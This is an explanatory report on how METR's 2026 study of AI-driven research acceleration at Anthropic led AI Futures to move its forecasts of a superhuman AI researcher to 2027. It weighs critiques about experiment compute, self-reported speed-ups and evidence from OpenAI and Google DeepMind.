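The largest cause of the later dates in AI Futures' December 2025 forecast was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding, and the evidence for that estimate was thin. METR's trials had studied open-source developers, and the polls of Anthropic's staff recorded opinions. A more direct test is to compare how fast a company's models improve now with how fast they improved before AI gave much help, but doing that properly requires the company's internal data.

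METR got access to data from inside AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Its result surprised AI Futures so much that the project moved its forecasts back to 2027 within a week.

### METR's study of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic and did roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

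In return for this access, Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR added that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

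The main evidence that METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affect this result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the trend. An earlier Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at about 1.7x, and adding the latest internal models raised it to 1.9x. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI.)

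The choice of method matters more than the confidence interval suggests, with alternative analyses giving results from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's models were also close to the maximum score on a growing number of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

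METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely progress on such tasks reflects progress in the wider world.

METR then guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it thought that factors besides AI had helped to start the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted, so outsiders cannot check them, even though much of the later argument depends on that figure.

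There are some reasons to trust METR's word. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR criticised the redactions while acknowledging that it could lose future access by doing so.

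METR's figure was also close to Anthropic's own. In a public report in August, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, and that Anthropic considered a higher value plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

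Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

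### How AI Futures got 1.7x

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues needed to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI, because only that part drives the feedback loop in their model. If progress runs at 1.9x and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would produce a pace of about 1.7x. Starting from a round 2x would give 1.8x. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) settled on 1.7x in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

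The result depends heavily on both of METR's numbers:

| Total pace of progress | AI's part if it caused 80% of the acceleration | AI's part if it caused half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (METR's lower plausible value) | 1.24x | 1.15x |
| 1.4x (all developers' models included) | 1.32x | 1.20x |
| 1.9x (Anthropic's index) | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| 3x (METR's upper plausible value) | 2.60x | 2.00x |

AI Futures had thought such a pace very unlikely. The most aggressive forecast its model produced in August used Kokotajlo's settings and gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026.

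The project also said that 1.7x was five months ahead of AI 2027. That would correspond to about April 2027 in the scenario, just after OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder. But a simple calculation puts Anthropic roughly on schedule. In the scenario, better algorithms supply half of all progress, so a 1.7x overall pace requires a 2.4x research speed-up, and OpenBrain reaches 3x in January 2027.

Diminishing returns probably explain the difference. The speed-ups in AI 2027 compare the pace of research with AI to the pace without it at the same moment. METR measured how fast models improved, after a year in which faster research had used up many of the easier ideas. Reaching the same measured pace therefore takes more help from AI than the simple arithmetic implies.

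Even the less flattering comparison is a large change from February, when the research speed-up had the worst score of anything AI Futures graded. The project's estimate for 2025 could still have been correct, with only its forecast for 2026 much too low. METR thought that factors other than AI had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and in one version of its November calculation AI Futures assumed that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2x in May 2026. If that is right, the part of the speed-up above 1x grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months.

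### What a doubling implies about researchers

A company whose models improve twice as fast because of AI must have researchers who work far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why. Cotra had no part in METR's study and did not see the unredacted version. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. If training computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
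2. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, speeding up labour alone has only a square-root effect, so labour has to be four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the labour speed-up needed to keep it going might be about 10x.

A 10x speed-up in this sense is like having researchers read, think, talk and type ten times as fast as normal. That is much more than giving each researcher nine assistants. Cotra doubted that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

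In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October 2026 they were reporting a speed-up of about 12x. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The respondents have the same reasons to exaggerate as those in earlier surveys, and nobody has checked their answers against a trial.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models and estimated with each that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity. The calculation assumes that a line of code was worth as much in 2026 as before 2025. If AI writes longer or less useful code, the true gain is smaller. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

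Estimates of the speed-up from AI inside Anthropic therefore ranged from a little over 2x to 12x. Only the upper part of that range fits METR's central figures well.

### The November forecasts

AI Futures published its update on 10 November, five days after METR's study and less than three months after its previous forecast. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In January, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had been December 2030 and Lifland's had been January 2035.

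Many things influenced the authors, but METR's study was the largest single influence. They tested its implications with several methods, most of them simple:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
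| Extend the growing effect of each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x pace in November 2026 | median February 2027 |

The first method gives two dates because allowing for uncertainty in the settings changes the result. The fourth method gives December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier. Davidson's model applies only if better software can keep the feedback loop going without more chips.

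Several of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which makes them conservative in that respect. But they are not independent, because most use Anthropic's data and all assume that recent growth will continue until AI can do research without people.

The last row comes from many runs of the full AI Futures model with different settings, counting only the runs that matched METR's result. Those runs typically reached an SAR in February 2027, only three months after the post. Also requiring the 1.2x pace in May 2026 moved the dates later, because runs chosen only for reaching 1.7x in November had usually been accelerating even faster.

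This February date is the least convincing in the table. August's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to a pace that high, so the method relies on extreme runs of the model. If the model has the wrong structure, those runs may match the observed pace for the wrong reasons. In the typical matching run, AI's research taste already equaled a median researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training, and with Epoch AI's tests, in which models struggled to identify the main findings of their own work.

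The authors examined the model's settings and structure to find out why it had gone wrong, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Kokotajlo's August estimates show the size of the miss. He thought AI was making coding twice as fast, which by Greenblatt's formula makes overall progress only about 1.11 times as fast if coding is half of the work. A 1.7x speed-up would require AI to be helping researchers far more than he thought, or a given amount of help to produce far more progress. The other possibility is that METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI, as critics soon argued.

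### Experiment compute

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings. Two weeks later, Tadepalli withdrew much of that support in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments, which also speeds up research.

Tadepalli used Greenblatt's model, in which

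software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If a company has twice as much experiment compute as its past trend would have given it, software improves 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. If software accounts for two thirds of all progress, overall progress is then 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

Anthropic also had a good reason to buy more chips, because each researcher can use more of them as researchers become more productive. A company that saw large gains from AI but left its experiment budget on trend would be wasting those gains. In a follow-up on 28 November, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculated that allowing for this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to below half. As a rough calculation, if labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect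 under the exponents, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Tadepalli's argument is about what Anthropic should have done, since he had no figures for its experiment budget. METR saw internal data and may have allowed for it. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, their effect could also be counted as an indirect effect of AI. Separating the two effects still matters for a forecast, because a better model can go to every researcher at once, while additional chips have to be bought or rented from a limited supply.

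### Whether a sevenfold speed-up is believable

Tadepalli also objected to the size of the labour speed-up. His first explainer had used 7x, which he found was enough to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He later calculated that, if the speed-up were 7x, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, rather than give up the latest AI. He suspected that its researchers would reject both trades.

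OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. At the median, they said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same method, the headcount answer converts to a 1.29-times speed-up if a team's output grows with the square root of its size, and the computing power answer converts to a 1.34-times speed-up in Greenblatt's model.

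| | Share of researchers a company would give up | Share of compute it would give up | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the 7x estimate | 98% | 91% | 7x |
| OpenAI researchers' median answers | 40% | 30% | about 1.3x |

A labour speed-up of 1.3x would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thought the true effect was slightly higher.

The comparison is less damaging to METR than it looks, because OpenAI asked about trading the latest models for GPT-5.2, which was itself useful, not about giving up AI altogether. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers 1.3 times as fast, the total speed-up would be about 1.7x, but overall progress would still be only about 1.2 times as fast. The researchers also worked at a different company, and people may be no better at judging hypothetical trades than at judging time saved.

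Tadepalli's own experience suggests how someone can sincerely give a high estimate that is still misleading. He wrote his review of METR's study in eight hours and thought it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold speed-up. But that was one burst of work that suited AI, and he would not have claimed the same speed-up for all his work. He also suspected that asking for a multiple encourages large answers. Someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

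AI Futures had already acknowledged that self-reports might be too high, and only some of its methods use them. Its straight-line extrapolation uses the recent pace of progress, so it would still give an early date if staff had exaggerated. The critics therefore need another explanation for the rise in Anthropic's scores. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling experiment compute and adding a 1.3x labour speed-up would give a pace of about 1.4x. This is well below the 1.9x on Anthropic's index but matches METR's result when it included all developers. Much of the dispute is about which of those two measurements is more accurate.

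### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli also objected to the step from an SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research but still expect progress to stall, because AI also needs data and practice in fields where nobody can easily score the results. METR studied how far AI speeds up AI research, so its study contains no evidence against this view. Tadepalli found such a bottleneck plausible but had not examined it enough to take a firm position.

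AI Futures thought an SAR likely in 2027 but gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance by the end of that year, so it did not treat the step from one to the other as automatic. Tadepalli summarised this as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, which goes further than AI Futures did, since in its terms superintelligence comes after TED-AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagreed with Tadepalli's sceptics and expected an SAR to lead quickly to AI that could do everything else, because companies would use it to build better AI.

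Mowshowitz nevertheless put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people had started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a serious possibility. He also pointed out that small differences in the rate of acceleration can move the date greatly.

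Mowshowitz was equally critical of how late the reaction came. Six weeks before METR's study, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Greenblatt, whose formula both sides were using, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz thought anyone who had taken the companies' statements seriously should have revised their forecasts months earlier. If he was right, some of AI Futures' large November revision corrected for giving evidence too little weight in August.

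### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's own account

Reports from the other leading companies describe a smaller effect. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without help. In October, they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

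The success rate doubled in seven months, but that doesn't imply a very large labour speed-up. If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 54% as long, a labour speed-up of 1.85x. By Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would be about 1.27 times as fast. Partial help on the other tasks would raise this figure, and time spent preparing and checking the agents' work would lower it.

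Naam used OpenAI's and Google's data to question forecasts based on benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the time horizons predicted from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in AI 2027 or METR's trend. METR's measurement of Anthropic also rests on benchmark scores, so it too could overstate progress on real research.

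Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

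This is the most direct counterpart to METR's result, because both compare a company's current rate of improvement on an index with its past rate. Tadepalli also argued that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models had caught up with public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be hard to explain if the best internal models gave their owners a decisive advantage in research. He acknowledged that Google DeepMind might still be behind on unreleased models.

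The evidence became less clear at the end of November, when The News International (November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark included no measurement, so it is weaker evidence than the October figures. It could reflect a real change since October, or a looser use of the term, which can cover any use of AI to build AI.

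Anthropic's account supports part of METR's reasoning. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of what OpenBrain used in late 2025 in AI 2027. That fits METR's conclusion that larger training runs had not caused the acceleration. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with Tadepalli's argument that additional chips for experiments caused some of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI.
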